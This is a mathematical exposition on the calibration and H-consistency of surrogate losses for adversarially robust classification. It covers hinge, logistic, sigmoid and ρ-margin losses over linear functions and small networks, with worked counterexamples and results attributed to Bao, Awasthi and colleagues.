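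The table gives conditional risks for five linear functions at the input x₀ = (1, 0), with η = 1/2 and Euclidean perturbations of radius γ = 0.1. The coordinates of x are x₁ and x₂. All five functions belong to the bounded family with W = B = 1, and the last two also belong to the unit-norm family.

| h(x) | Scores in the ball | Hinge | Logistic | Sigmoid, k = 1 | Adversarial zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
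| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 0.1·x₂ | −0.01 to 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 |
| x₂ | −0.1 to 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1/2 |

Under the hinge loss, the zero function and the constant 1 have the same risk, so minimising the surrogate does not favour the constant 1, which is robust. Under the logistic loss, zero is strictly better than the constant 1, but the constant 0.01 is also robust, and its conditional risk exceeds the minimum of 1 by only about 0.00002. Robust and non-robust functions can both be arbitrarily close to the minimum, so a low surrogate risk does not distinguish between them.

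### Does the result depend on how a zero score counts?

One might object that the proof relies on the convention for classifying a score of zero. If zero counted as a prediction of +1, the zero function would robustly predict +1 and have an adversarial risk of 1/2, the best possible.

The objection does not apply to the function 0.1·x₂. Its scores are strictly positive at some points of the ball and strictly negative at others, so the adversary can produce an error under either label, regardless of the convention for zero scores. Its hinge estimation error is 0.01, and that of 0.001·x₂ is 0.0001, but the target estimation error is 1/2 for both. Any bound must therefore have f(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t > 0, and the convention affects only the value of f at zero. The sequence x₂/n also violates H-consistency, because its hinge estimation error tends to zero while its target estimation error stays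 at 1/2.

This version of the argument works only if H contains functions with arbitrarily small slopes. Families that only put upper limits on the weights contain such functions, but the family of unit-norm linear functions does not.

### Linear functions of unit norm

The unit-norm family is where the subject began. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex margin loss is calibrated with respect to the adversarial zero-one loss for these functions. Their surrogates were ordinary margin losses φ(y·h(x)), which take the score at the original input. With ‖w‖ = 1 and a Euclidean adversary, ℓ_γ equals 1 exactly when the margin is at most γ, so both losses depend on the score s = h(x) alone. At η = 1/2, convexity gives

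½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) ≥ φ(0),

with equality at s = 0. A function with that score has its decision boundary running through the input.

In practice, adversarial training uses the supremum-based loss, which for unit-norm functions is φ(y·h(x) − γ). Awasthi, Frank and colleagues showed that convex losses still carry no general guarantee in this version. For convex φ, the conditional risk at η = 1/2 is at least φ(−γ), and a function whose boundary runs through x₀ attains this minimum. In the table that function is x₂, which has a logistic risk of 1.07, against 1.25 for the robust x₁. Under the hinge loss the two tie. Because the scores of x₂ range from −γ to γ under perturbation, the convention for a score of zero does not matter.

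In this family, the logistic loss also fails when the labels are only nearly even. For γ = 0.1 and η = 0.52, the conditional risk at x₀ is lowest for functions that score about 0.084 there. Their lowest score in the ball is about −0.016, so even the exact minimiser changes sign within the adversary's reach. This happens for every η from 1/2 up to about 0.524, and for γ = 0.3 up to about 0.564. In the bounded family, the learner could instead choose a small positive constant, which would be robust. Unit-norm functions cannot be constant, so they can only become robust by moving the boundary away from x₀, and when the labels are nearly even, moving it far enough raises the logistic risk above its minimum.

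### Calibration and pseudo-calibration

The 2020 theorem was correct, but its original proof used a non-standard definition of calibration. The standard definition, H-calibration, compares the conditional risk of h at an input x with the lowest conditional risk that any function in H reaches at the same x. The definition in the original proof used the lowest conditional risk that any function in H reaches at any input. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues call this pseudo-calibration.

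The origin shows why the difference matters. Every linear function without a bias scores zero there, so its adversarial conditional risk is 1. At η = 1/2, a risk of 1/2 is possible at inputs further out, but the conditional risk of a convex margin loss at the origin is φ(0), the lowest possible at any input. Pseudo-calibration therefore fails at the origin, even though the learner has no choice there and every function has zero regret in the proper sense. In the first version of the 2021 paper, Awasthi and colleagues therefore noted that they could not infer from the 2020 result that convex losses fail to be H-calibrated for linear functions.

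Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, closed the gap by taking an input more than γ from the origin, where some linear functions are robust. The first version had shown that convex losses fail uniform calibration, which requires, for each ε, a single δ that works at all inputs and all values of η. A loss can fail this requirement and still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, where δ may depend on x and η. Awasthi and colleagues showed that convex losses also fail ordinary calibration, and that one distinguishing input is enough to prove it, whereas the earlier theorem required every input to be distinguishing. A corrigendum by Bao and colleagues adopts the standard definition and reaches the same negative theorem after small changes to the proof.

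The result extends to generalised linear models, g(w·x) + b, if g is continuous and the bias can make every score in the ball around the origin positive, or every score negative. The scores in this ball run from g(−γ) + b to g(γ) + b, whatever the direction of w. When both labels are equally likely, the bias that centres this range on zero gives the lowest convex surrogate risk. If g is the ReLU and γ = 0.1, that bias is −0.05 and the scores run from −0.05 to 0.05. For the ReLU, the condition on the bias limit is G > γ; the first version of the 2021 paper required G > 1 + γ.

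### The sigmoid fails too

Dropping convexity does not by itself solve the problem. The sigmoid loss is neither convex nor unbounded, but it is symmetric, which means that φ(t) + φ(−t) is the same for all t. For 1 − tanh(kt) the sum is always 2. In the one-input example, −M ≤ −m implies φ(−M) ≥ φ(−m), and so

½φ(m) + ½φ(−M) ≥ ½φ(m) + ½φ(−m) = φ(0).

The zero function again attains the minimum. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so f(t) ≥ 1/2 for the supremum-based version of every non-increasing symmetric loss. In the table, the sigmoid risk is 1.00 for both constants, as with the hinge loss.

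Bao and colleagues point out that symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid and ramp losses, tolerate randomly flipped training labels well but are not calibrated for the adversarial problem when used as ordinary margin losses over unit-norm linear functions. (The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1.) They fail because, when both labels are equally likely at an input, every score has the same conditional risk, including scores within γ of the boundary.

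Whether the supremum-based sigmoid fails depends more on the family than it does for the convex losses. Over unit-norm linear functions, taking the supremum shifts the sigmoid by γ, and the shifted loss is no longer symmetric. It is higher on average for scores near zero, which is why the table has 1.10 for x₂ and only 1.04 for the robust x₁. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues found that a sigmoid with a shift of 0.2 is calibrated for this family. This advantage disappears once H contains zero or functions close to it, because the shift comes entirely from how much h varies within the ball, and flat functions don't vary.

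A loss therefore needs φ(t) + φ(−t) to be higher near zero than away from it. For a convex loss, this sum is lowest at zero, and for a symmetric loss, it is constant. For the ρ-margin loss, it is 2 at zero and falls to 1 once |t| reaches ρ.

### A worst case over distributions

One counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee for all distributions, and the proof uses an extreme one, a single input that is equally likely to have either label. The theorem does not imply that adversarial training fails on a given dataset. It is also consistent with the surrogate risk being an upper bound on the adversarial risk. In the example the surrogate risk is at least 1, so the bound holds but is uninformative, because the adversarial risk cannot exceed 1.

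How much the argument matters on other data depends on how uncertain the labels are. Suppose that H contains all constants. At an input with η = 0.55, the zero function has a logistic regret of only about 0.007 but a target regret of 0.55, so a learner who stops at a surrogate estimation error of 0.01 may still have a classifier that fails completely under attack. At η = 0.95, the zero function's logistic regret is about 0.71, so even rough minimisation rules it out. Convex losses can be calibrated under a noise condition that keeps η away from 1/2. The argument matters little when labels are nearly certain, although a surrogate can still miss the best function in H for other reasons.

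Bao and colleagues illustrate this with less extreme data. They compared the best linear classifiers under a shifted hinge loss and under a shifted ramp loss, which is calibrated. With the hinge loss, 10.4% of the points lay within 0.1 of the decision boundary, compared with 1.2% for the ramp loss. The hinge classifier had the lower ordinary error rate, but the ramp classifier made fewer errors under attack. This single example uses linear functions, so it gives little idea of how big the effect is in large networks.

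Awasthi, Frank and colleagues go further and suggest that the lack of calibration may explain why networks are so much less accurate under attack than on unaltered images. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation. The CIFAR10 network that Yin and colleagues cite was robust on almost all its training images and failed mainly on new ones. If it was trained with cross-entropy, as is usual, then a convex surrogate worked well on the training images, and a calibrated loss would not obviously have prevented the errors on new ones.

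## Which losses do have an adversarial H-consistency bound?

When labels are evenly split, minimising a surrogate can favour robust functions only if φ(t) + φ(−t) is higher near zero than further out. Bao and colleagues built a family of losses on this requirement. They call a margin loss "quasi-concave even" if φ(t) + φ(−t) is a quasi-concave function of t, meaning that it never rises again once it has started to fall. Since the sum has the same value at t and −t, it never increases as t moves away from zero.

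### A condition for linear functions

Bao and colleagues' theorem is for unit-norm linear functions and ordinary margin losses. As Awasthi and colleagues restated it in 2021, it covers losses that are bounded, non-increasing and quasi-concave even, with φ(−1) > φ(1). Such a loss is pseudo-calibrated with respect to ℓ_γ if and only if

φ(γ) + φ(−γ) > φ(1) + φ(−1).

In this family, every score s lies between −1 and 1, and a function is robust at x exactly when its score lies outside the interval from −γ to γ. The left side is the sum's minimum over non-robust scores, and the right side is its minimum over all scores. If the two sides were equal, a score of γ would have the lowest possible risk at η = 1/2 even though the adversary can reach the decision boundary.

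The condition is also sufficient when one label is more likely. For η above 1/2, the conditional risk is

½[φ(s) + φ(−s)] + (η − ½)[φ(s) − φ(−s)],

and both parts are lowest at s = 1. A non-robust score raises the part with the sum by at least half the difference between the two sides of the condition, whatever η is. A robustly wrong score is negative, so the part with the difference is at least zero, whereas at s = 1 it is −(η − ½)[φ(−1) − φ(1)]. Every mistake therefore has a positive surrogate regret.

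For the ρ-margin loss, φ(t) + φ(−t) is 2 − |t|/ρ when |t| is at most ρ, and 1 beyond that, so the condition reduces to ρ > γ. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the sum is 1.8 at t = γ and 1 at t = 1, so the loss qualifies. It fails with ρ = 0.05, because a correct score of 0.07 already has zero loss even though the boundary is only 0.07 away, which is less than γ.

This result concerns pseudo-calibration, and Awasthi and colleagues note that it does not carry over to the standard definition. The problem is inputs just over γ from the origin. At an input of length r, a unit-norm function can score at most r. If r is at most ρ and the labels are evenly split, a score of γ has a ρ-margin regret of (r − γ)/(2ρ) but an adversarial regret of 1/2. For r = 0.11, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the surrogate regret is 0.01, and it tends to zero as r approaches γ. If all the probability lies at such an input, these regrets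 are also the estimation errors, so no useful bound for this family can hold for all distributions. Adding a bias solves this problem, because the family then includes constant functions, which can have a clearly positive or negative score at every input.

A bias can create a different problem if its limit is too small. Awasthi and colleagues considered functions of the form (w·x)₊ + b, with ‖w‖ = 1 and b between −G and G, where G > 1 + γ. They proved that the ρ-margin loss is pseudo-calibrated for this family if and only if G ≥ ρ > γ. The scores run from −G to 1 + G, so positive scores can be larger in magnitude than negative ones. Suppose G = 1.2, ρ = 2 and an input of length 1 has η = 0.45. The lowest score, −1.2, has a conditional risk of 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67. The highest, 2.2, has a risk of 0.55, so minimising the surrogate selects the less likely label. If G is at least ρ, both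 labels can reach a loss of zero, which removes this bias towards +1. With no limit on b, the loss is also calibrated in the standard sense whenever ρ > γ.

### From the score at x to the lowest score in the ball

For networks, a loss that uses only the score at x can miss adversarial errors. The ordinary ρ-margin loss is zero when the margin at x is ρ, but the adversary can still change the sign if the score falls faster than ρ/γ per unit of distance. The supremum-based ρ-margin loss uses the lowest margin in the γ-ball around x, so it does not require ρ to exceed γ.

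Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for one-hidden-layer networks without a bias and inputs more than γ from the origin, this surrogate is pseudo-calibrated if ΛW(1 − γ) ≥ ρ. The left side is the highest minimum score that such a network can achieve over the ball of radius γ around an input of length 1. The network achieves this when all its hidden weight vectors point in the direction of the input.

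Awasthi and colleagues (2022) gave an H-consistency bound for the same surrogate, over linear functions and networks with a bounded bias. The derivation uses only the ranges of scores these functions can have. As before, let m and M be the lowest and highest scores of h in the ball around x, so the surrogate loss is φ(m) for the label +1 and φ(−M) for −1. Since m ≤ M, m and −M cannot both be positive, and the ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every margin of zero or less. Every function therefore has a loss of exactly 1 under at least one label.

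How low the loss can be under the other label depends on the family. Let a(x) be the highest value of m that functions in H reach or approach at x. For the bounded linear functions,

a(x) = B + W·max(‖x‖ − γ, 0).

If an input is more than γ from the origin, the best weights point towards it. For closer inputs, any non-zero weights lower the worst score, so the constant function B is best. The largest amount by which H can reduce the loss at x is A(x) = min{a(x), ρ}/ρ. The table gives the regrets when +1 is the more likely label (η ≥ 1/2). The other case is the same with the signs reversed.

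| Scores of h in the ball | Conditional surrogate risk | Surrogate regret | Adversarial regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change sign, or include zero | 1 | η·A(x) | η |
| Negative throughout | at least 1 − (1 − η)·A(x) | at least (2η − 1)·A(x) | 2η − 1 |
| Positive throughout | at least 1 − η·A(x) | at least 0 | 0 |

In every row, the surrogate regret is at least A(x) times the adversarial regret. A(x) is smallest within γ of the origin, where it equals min{B, ρ}/ρ. The general theorem on H-consistency bounds therefore applies with Γ(s) = ρs/min{B, ρ}, and for every distribution and every h in H,

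R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ (ρ/min{B, ρ})·[R_φ̃(h) − R_φ̃(H) + M_φ̃(H)] − M_γ(H).

Zhong gives explicit formulas for the two minimizability gaps:

- M_γ(H) = R_γ(H) − E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}]
- M_φ̃(H) = R_φ̃(H) − E[1 − max{η(x), 1 − η(x)}·A(x)]

With ρ = 1, the factor in front of the bracket is 4 for B = 0.25, 2 for B = 0.5 and 1 for B ≥ 1. If both gaps are zero, a surrogate estimation error of 0.01 then limits the adversarial estimation error to 0.04, 0.02 or 0.01 respectively. The corresponding limit for the supremum-based hinge loss with B ≥ 1 is 0.505. If the surrogate gap is positive but at most ε, even an exact minimiser of the surrogate may have an adversarial estimation error of up to ρε/min{B, ρ}.

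For one-hidden-layer networks with a bias, ΛB replaces B, and the factor is ρ/min{ΛB, ρ}. Zhong has no closed formula for a(x) in this family. A network with zero hidden weights is constant and can score ΛB everywhere, so a(x) is at least ΛB. When the ball contains the origin, a(x) equals ΛB, because every network scores at most ΛB at the origin. The smallest value of a(x) is therefore ΛB, so using the simple factor doesn't loosen the bound.

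### Is the factor the best possible?

A single input at the origin shows that the factor of 4 cannot be smaller. Let η = 0.7, ρ = 1 and B = 0.25. Both gaps are zero because there is only one input.

| Constant function | Surrogate risk | Surrogate estimation error | Adversarial risk | Adversarial estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.825 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.175 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.925 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

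The zero function and the robustly wrong function −0.25 both have an adversarial estimation error of exactly four times their surrogate estimation error.

Awasthi and colleagues prove this in general. For any t between 0 and 1, there are a distribution and a function in H for which the adversarial estimation error plus its gap equals t, while the surrogate estimation error plus its gap is arbitrarily close to t·min{B, ρ}/ρ. The bound is tight if T₂ is nowhere larger than T₁, and this condition holds because the two are equal for this surrogate.

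They also illustrate the bound with a simulation on the interval from −1 to 1, with γ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and ten million samples. The point x = 1 with label −1 has probability 1/16, and so does x = −1 with label +1. The remaining 7/8 has label −1 and lies just below 0.1, following a normal distribution with mean 0.1 − σ and standard deviation σ, cut off above the mean. With these settings the bound reduces to R_γ(h) ≤ R_φ̃(h). They compare the two risks for h(x) = −5x and report that the bound becomes tight as σ tends to zero.

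At the two isolated points, the lowest margin in the ball is 4.5, so both losses are 0. At a cluster point, the lowest margin is 5(x − 0.1), which is at most −5σ, so both losses are 1. Both risks are therefore 7/8 for every positive σ, up to sampling error. The supremum-based hinge and sigmoid risks in the same simulation approach 7/8 only as the cluster tightens.

The simulation confirms that the surrogate risk can equal the adversarial risk, but it involves no training and uses a poor function. If the cluster is tight, h(x) = −5x − 1 is robustly correct on both isolated points and nearly all of the cluster. All three surrogates come close to equality, so the simulation gives no reason to prefer the ρ-margin loss.

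### The trivial case

The bound reduces to R_γ(h) ≤ R_φ̃(h) whenever B ≥ ρ, not only in the simulation. In that case, for every input and either label, some function in H has zero surrogate loss, so A(x) = 1. The lowest conditional surrogate risk is then min{η, 1 − η}, the same as the lowest conditional adversarial risk. When the gaps are substituted into the bound, everything except the two risks of h cancels. This inequality also follows without any consistency theory, because the supremum-based ρ-margin loss is never below the adversarial zero-one loss.

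Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge this and call such bounds "trivial cases", but argue that they are still valid and worth studying because no tighter ones hold for all distributions. This is correct, but an inequality can be the best possible and still follow directly from the definitions. The hinge loss also lies above the adversarial zero-one loss, so R_γ(h) ≤ R_φ̃(h) holds for it too, yet it has no useful H-consistency bound.

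The two losses have different minima. With B ≥ 1, the lowest conditional hinge risk is 2·min{η, 1 − η}, twice the lowest adversarial risk. At an input with evenly split labels, the hinge risk is therefore at least 1, so it never gives a useful upper limit on the adversarial risk. The ρ-margin risk can be as low as 1/2 there. If it is reduced to 0.51, the adversarial risk is at most 0.51, within 0.01 of the best possible.

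The linear functions compared earlier at x₀ = (1, 0), with γ = 0.1 and evenly split labels, show the same thing. With ρ = 0.5, the non-robust functions 0, 0.1·x₂ and x₂ have a supremum-based ρ-margin risk of 1, and the robust functions 1 and x₁ have a risk of 1/2. These values equal their adversarial risks. The trivial inequality is useful because the surrogate and the adversarial loss have the same lowest conditional risk at every input.

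### What the bound adds when the bias is small

If B is smaller than ρ, the bound can improve on R_γ(h) ≤ R_φ̃(h). In the example at the origin, the constant function 0.25 minimises the surrogate risk, at 0.825. This inequality shows that the function's adversarial risk is at most 0.825, but the H-consistency bound lowers that limit to 0.3, which is the true value.

The improvement comes from a floor in the surrogate. No function in H can have a loss below 1 − A(x) at x, so part of the surrogate risk reflects the limits on the scores and not a lack of robustness. Subtracting the floor and dividing by A(x) gives

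1 − (1 − φ̃(h, x, y))/A(x),

which runs from 0 to 1 over functions in H and still lies above ℓ_γ. Even when B < ρ, then, the bound rests on one loss lying above another, but only after a correction that depends on H.

The published bound makes this correction with a single factor for all inputs, chosen for those near the origin, so it can be weaker than the simple inequality. Let ρ = 1, B = 0.25, W = 1 and γ = 0.1, and suppose every input has length at least 0.85 and its label is certain. Functions in H can reach a worst score of at least 1 at each of these inputs, so there is no floor to subtract. If h has a surrogate risk of 0.2, the simple inequality limits its adversarial risk to 0.2, while the published bound, whose factor here is 4, limits it only to 0.8.

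This weakness disappears if every input is known to have length at least r, with r > γ. The same derivation then gives the factor ρ/min{B + W(r − γ), ρ}, which in the example is 2 for r = 0.35 and 1 for r = 0.85.

The learner can also avoid a large factor by choosing a smaller ρ, as Awasthi and colleagues recommend when B is known. Any ρ up to B gives a factor of 1. For linear functions, dividing w and b by the same positive number leaves the adversarial risk unchanged, so the best-in-class adversarial risk is the same for every positive B. A factor above 1 therefore reflects the width of the loss relative to the scores in H. But the factor alone is a poor guide to choosing ρ, because as ρ shrinks, the surrogate approaches the adversarial zero-one loss, which the learner wanted to avoid minimising directly.

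### The price of a bounded loss

The ρ-margin loss is not convex, so a gradient-based method may stop far from the lowest surrogate risk. Its slope is −1/ρ for margins between 0 and ρ and zero everywhere else. In the supremum-based version, an example affects the gradient only if h already classifies it robustly, with a worst margin below ρ. Examples that h misclassifies, or that the adversary can flip, have no effect.

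The function h(x) = −5x from the simulation is an extreme case. The cluster points have negative worst margins, and the two isolated points have worst margins of 4.5, well above ρ = 1, so the gradient of the ρ-margin surrogate risk is zero. A gradient method started from this function would stay there, with an adversarial risk of 7/8, even though lowering the bias to −1 would remove almost all the errors. The hinge loss has a slope of −1 on the cluster points, so a gradient step would lower the bias and start to correct them.

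The H-consistency bound does not exclude this outcome, because it is an inequality between estimation errors and the surrogate estimation error of h(x) = −5x is close to 7/8. By contrast, the minimum of a convex surrogate over linear functions is easy to approach, but approaching it guarantees little about the adversarial risk.

For a quasi-concave even loss φ, the sum φ(t) + φ(−t) is at most its value at zero, 2φ(0). Losses are non-negative, so φ(−t) is at most 2φ(0) for every t. If φ is non-increasing, it must therefore level off as errors get worse, though it need not become exactly flat. A convex loss cannot level off in this way unless it is constant.

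The shifted sigmoid φ(t) = 1 − tanh(t − 0.2) has a non-zero slope everywhere, and its supremum-based version has a linear H-consistency bound over the bounded linear functions with B = 1. A function whose scores change sign has a conditional risk of at least φ(0), about 1.197, while the constant function 1 has a risk of about 1.085 at η = 1/2. An adversarial regret of 1/2 therefore requires a surrogate regret of at least about 0.113, so the ratio of adversarial to surrogate regret is at most about 4.4. The ratio is smaller for sign changes at other values of η, and at most 1.34 for robustly wrong predictions. By the general theorem, the bound has a factor of about 4.4, compared with 1 for the ρ-margin loss with ρ ≤ 1.

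In return for the larger factor, the learner gets a usable gradient from examples that the adversary can only just flip. The slope of the shifted sigmoid is about −0.96 at a worst margin of zero but only about −0.0001 at a worst margin of −5, so badly misclassified examples still have almost no influence on training.

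## Why can a loss with a valid bound still miss the best classifier in the class?

Over bounded linear functions, the supremum-based ρ-margin loss has an H-consistency bound that holds for every distribution. But Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2021 that no continuous margin loss is H-consistent with respect to ℓ_γ over unit-norm linear functions. A companion theorem extends this result to the supremum-based version of every continuous, non-increasing loss, including the ρ-margin loss.

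The two results concern different families, but that alone does not reconcile them, because the ρ-margin loss can also miss the best classifier in the bounded family. The explanation lies in the minimizability gaps. When the surrogate estimation error is zero, the general bound still leaves

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ Γ(M_φ̃(H)) − M_γ(H).

If the right side is positive, an exact minimiser of the surrogate may have an adversarial risk above the lowest in H by up to that amount. For the ρ-margin loss with B ≥ ρ, Γ(s) = s and both losses have the same lowest conditional risk at every input, so the right side equals R_φ̃(H) − R_γ(H). The bound therefore implies H-consistency only on distributions where the lowest surrogate risk in H equals the lowest adversarial risk in H.

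### Two points within the adversary's reach

Consider two inputs on the line, −a and a, each with probability 1/2. The label is −1 at −a and +1 at a, with no noise. Suppose that a ≤ γ, and that H contains the functions wx + b with |w| ≤ W and |b| ≤ B, where B ≥ 1 ≥ ρ. The attack lowers each margin by γ|w|, so the worst margins are

- wa + b − γ|w| at a
- wa − b − γ|w| at −a

The two worst margins sum to 2(wa − γ|w|), which is never positive because a ≤ γ. So at least one of them is zero or negative, and no function in H is robustly correct at both points. A non-zero constant function is robustly correct at one point, so the best-in-class adversarial risk is 1/2.

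The hinge loss at a margin m is at least 1 − m, so its average over the two points is at least 1 minus half the sum of the worst margins. That sum is at most 0, so the average is at least 1. The zero function attains this value, so it exactly minimises the adversarial hinge risk, but its adversarial risk is 1.

The table gives the risks of four functions for a = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5.

| h(x) | Worst margin at −0.1 | Worst margin at 0.1 | Hinge | Logistic | ρ-margin | Adversarial zero-one |
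|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| x | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1 |

The zero function and the two robust constants have the same expected hinge loss. Only the zero function minimises the expected logistic loss, so a learner that minimises this loss perfectly gets the worst possible adversarial risk.

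Each input's label is certain here, so evenly split labels cannot be the cause. At each input, any function that is wrong under attack has an adversarial regret of 1 and a hinge regret of at least 1, so the pointwise inequality holds with Γ(s) = s. The problem arises when averaging over the inputs, because the constant 1 suits one input, the constant −1 suits the other, and no function suits both.

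| Loss | Lowest risk in H | Average of the lowest conditional risks | Minimizability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial hinge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Supremum-based ρ-margin | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Adversarial zero-one | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

For the hinge loss, the bound allows an exact minimiser to have a target estimation error of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the zero function has exactly this error. For the ρ-margin loss, the two gaps cancel, so the target estimation error on this distribution is never larger than the surrogate estimation error.

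The two losses differ in the penalty they give at the point the classifier has to get wrong. The constant 1 has a hinge loss of 0 at a and 2 at −a, so its total is the same as that of the zero function, which has a hinge loss of 1 at each point. Its ρ-margin loss at −a is only 1, the same as the zero function's, so being robust at a lowers its total loss.

### The ρ-margin loss can fail too

Suppose the points are farther apart, at −0.3 and 0.3, with γ = 0.1 and W = B = ρ = 1. The function h(x) = x has a worst-case margin of 0.2 at both points, so its adversarial risk is zero. Its ρ-margin loss is 0.8 at both points, so its surrogate risk is also 0.8. The constant function 1 has a loss of 0 at one point and 1 at the other, so its surrogate risk is 0.5.

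No robust function has a lower surrogate risk than the constant. If both worst margins are positive, they average 0.2w, so the surrogate risk is 1 − 0.2w, which is at least 0.8 because w cannot exceed 1. Every minimiser of the surrogate therefore gets one of the two points wrong and has an adversarial risk of 1/2, even though the family contains a classifier that makes no errors under attack.

The H-consistency bound holds in this example, but the surrogate gap is 1/2 and the adversarial gap is zero, so the bound allows a target estimation error of up to 1/2. The surrogate's minimisers have exactly that error. A bound can therefore hold for every distribution, and even be tight, without implying H-consistency.

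This happens because the limit on w keeps the learner from reaching a worst-case margin of ρ at both points. Getting full credit at one point then reduces the loss more than getting a fifth of the credit at each point does.

### The impossibility theorem

When the class is unit-norm linear functions, the learner cannot raise its margins by enlarging the weight vector w. Awasthi and colleagues use this in an example with inputs spread uniformly over the unit circle. Let θ be the angle of the input and t the angle of w, so the score is cos(θ − t). They choose an angle σ between 0 and π, set γ = cos(σ/2), and label each input by the sector it falls in.

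| Angle of the input | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 to σ | +1 |
| σ to π | −1 with probability 3/4, +1 with probability 1/4 |
| π to π + σ | −1 |
| π + σ to 2π | +1 |

A classifier is robust at an input only if its score there is larger than γ in absolute value, so the input must lie within σ/2 of the angle t or t + π. Every classifier is therefore robust on two opposite arcs of width σ and has an adversarial loss of 1 everywhere else. For t = σ/2, the arcs run from 0 to σ and from π to π + σ, and the classifier is correct throughout both. Its adversarial risk is 1 − σ/π, the lowest possible. Any other direction places part of an arc where some labels are wrong, so the best classifier is unique.

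The surrogate risk, however, is not lowest there. Its derivative with respect to t, taken at t = σ/2, is

(3/4π)·[φ(−γ) − φ(γ)].

If φ is larger at a margin of −γ than at a margin of γ, turning the weight vector towards smaller angles lowers the surrogate risk. The minimiser of the surrogate risk therefore has a higher adversarial risk than the best classifier in the class.

A loss can avoid this failure only if φ(−γ) = φ(γ). Since σ can be any angle between 0 and π, this equality must hold at every γ between 0 and 1, so φ must be even on the range of possible scores. But an even loss gives the same value to a correct score as to an incorrect one of the same size. If the upper half of the circle has label +1 and the lower half −1, every linear classifier has the same surrogate risk, including the one that is wrong everywhere. The theorem for supremum-based losses then follows because, for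 unit-norm functions, such a loss is φ(y(w·x) − γ), which is a continuous margin loss.

Because γ changes with σ, the argument rules out a single φ that works for every γ. For a fixed γ, it requires only that φ(−γ) = φ(γ). The supremum-based ρ-margin loss meets this condition because it equals 1 at unattacked margins of both −γ and γ. This loss picks out the best classifier on the circle above.

The conclusion still holds for a fixed γ, as in this example with two points on the real line, where the unit-norm family contains only the functions x and −x. Let γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, and let the data be 0.15 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, both labelled +1.

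| h(x) | Worst margin at 0.15 | Worst margin at −1 | ρ-margin risk, no supremum | ρ-margin risk, with supremum | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.05 | −1.10 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| −x | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The best classifier is x, but minimising either version of the loss gives −x, which is robust at the less likely point, though by a comfortable margin.

An elementary argument extends this to the supremum-based version of any continuous, non-increasing φ. Put the first point just beyond γ with a probability just over 1/2, and the second at −r, where r is between γ and 1. The best classifier is again x. In the limit, a consistent loss must satisfy

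φ(0) + φ(−r − γ) ≤ φ(r − γ) + φ(−2γ).

But φ is non-increasing, so φ(0) ≥ φ(r − γ) and φ(−r − γ) ≥ φ(−2γ). Both must be equalities, so φ is constant between 0 and r − γ. If the first point is at exactly γ, the worst margin of x there is zero, which counts as an error, so x is robust at neither point while −x is robust at one. The surrogate risk of x is still no higher than that of −x, so the loss is not consistent. The same argument applies to margin losses without the supremum, because φ(t) can be rewritten as a shifted loss evaluated at t − γ.

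### The Unit Circle experiment

Awasthi and colleagues tested the circle construction numerically with σ = π/2, which gives γ = √2/2 ≈ 0.71. They drew ten million samples and found the linear classifier that minimised each surrogate. They list the ramp and sigmoid losses as calibrated and the hinge and logistic losses as uncalibrated.

| Classifier | Loss calibrated | Angle of the weight vector | Adversarial risk |
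|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier | – | 0.7855 | 0.5000 |
| Hinge minimiser | no | 0.1420 | 0.5257 |
| Logistic minimiser | no | 0.1414 | 0.5258 |
| Ramp minimiser | yes | 0.1288 | 0.5263 |

The sigmoid minimiser has an angle of 0.1320, which lies between the angles of the ramp and logistic minimisers. The calibrated ramp loss does slightly worse than either convex loss, so calibration gave no advantage here.

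One can check the hinge result by hand. No score on the circle exceeds 1, so the hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, and the best weight vector points along the average of y·x. For these labels, that direction is (7, 1), which has an angle of 0.142. Taking the supremum adds γ to every classifier's loss, so the minimiser stays the same.

Minimising any of the four surrogates gives a direction near the angle 0, because that direction has the lowest ordinary error rate, 1/16. The most robust direction misclassifies a quarter of unaltered inputs. All of these errors lie outside its two robust arcs, where the adversarial loss is 1 regardless of the score's sign. The surrogates are still lower there when the sign is correct, so minimising them produces a classifier that gets more unaltered inputs right but is less robust.

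The hinge minimiser points 37 degrees away from the best direction, but its adversarial risk is only about 0.026 higher. For an angle t between 0 and π/4, the adversarial risk is 0.531 − t/(8π), so even the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate comes within 0.032 of the best adversarial risk. The adversary is also unusually strong, since it can move an input by 0.71 on a circle of radius 1. The experiment disproves consistency, but the two-point examples better show how large the error can be.

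### The claim that the theorem overturned

In their 2020 paper, Bao and colleagues stated that calibration is sufficient for consistency, and therefore that their calibrated losses were consistent for linear functions. The impossibility theorem contradicts this. They withdrew the statement in a corrigendum and credited Awasthi and colleagues with the counterexample.

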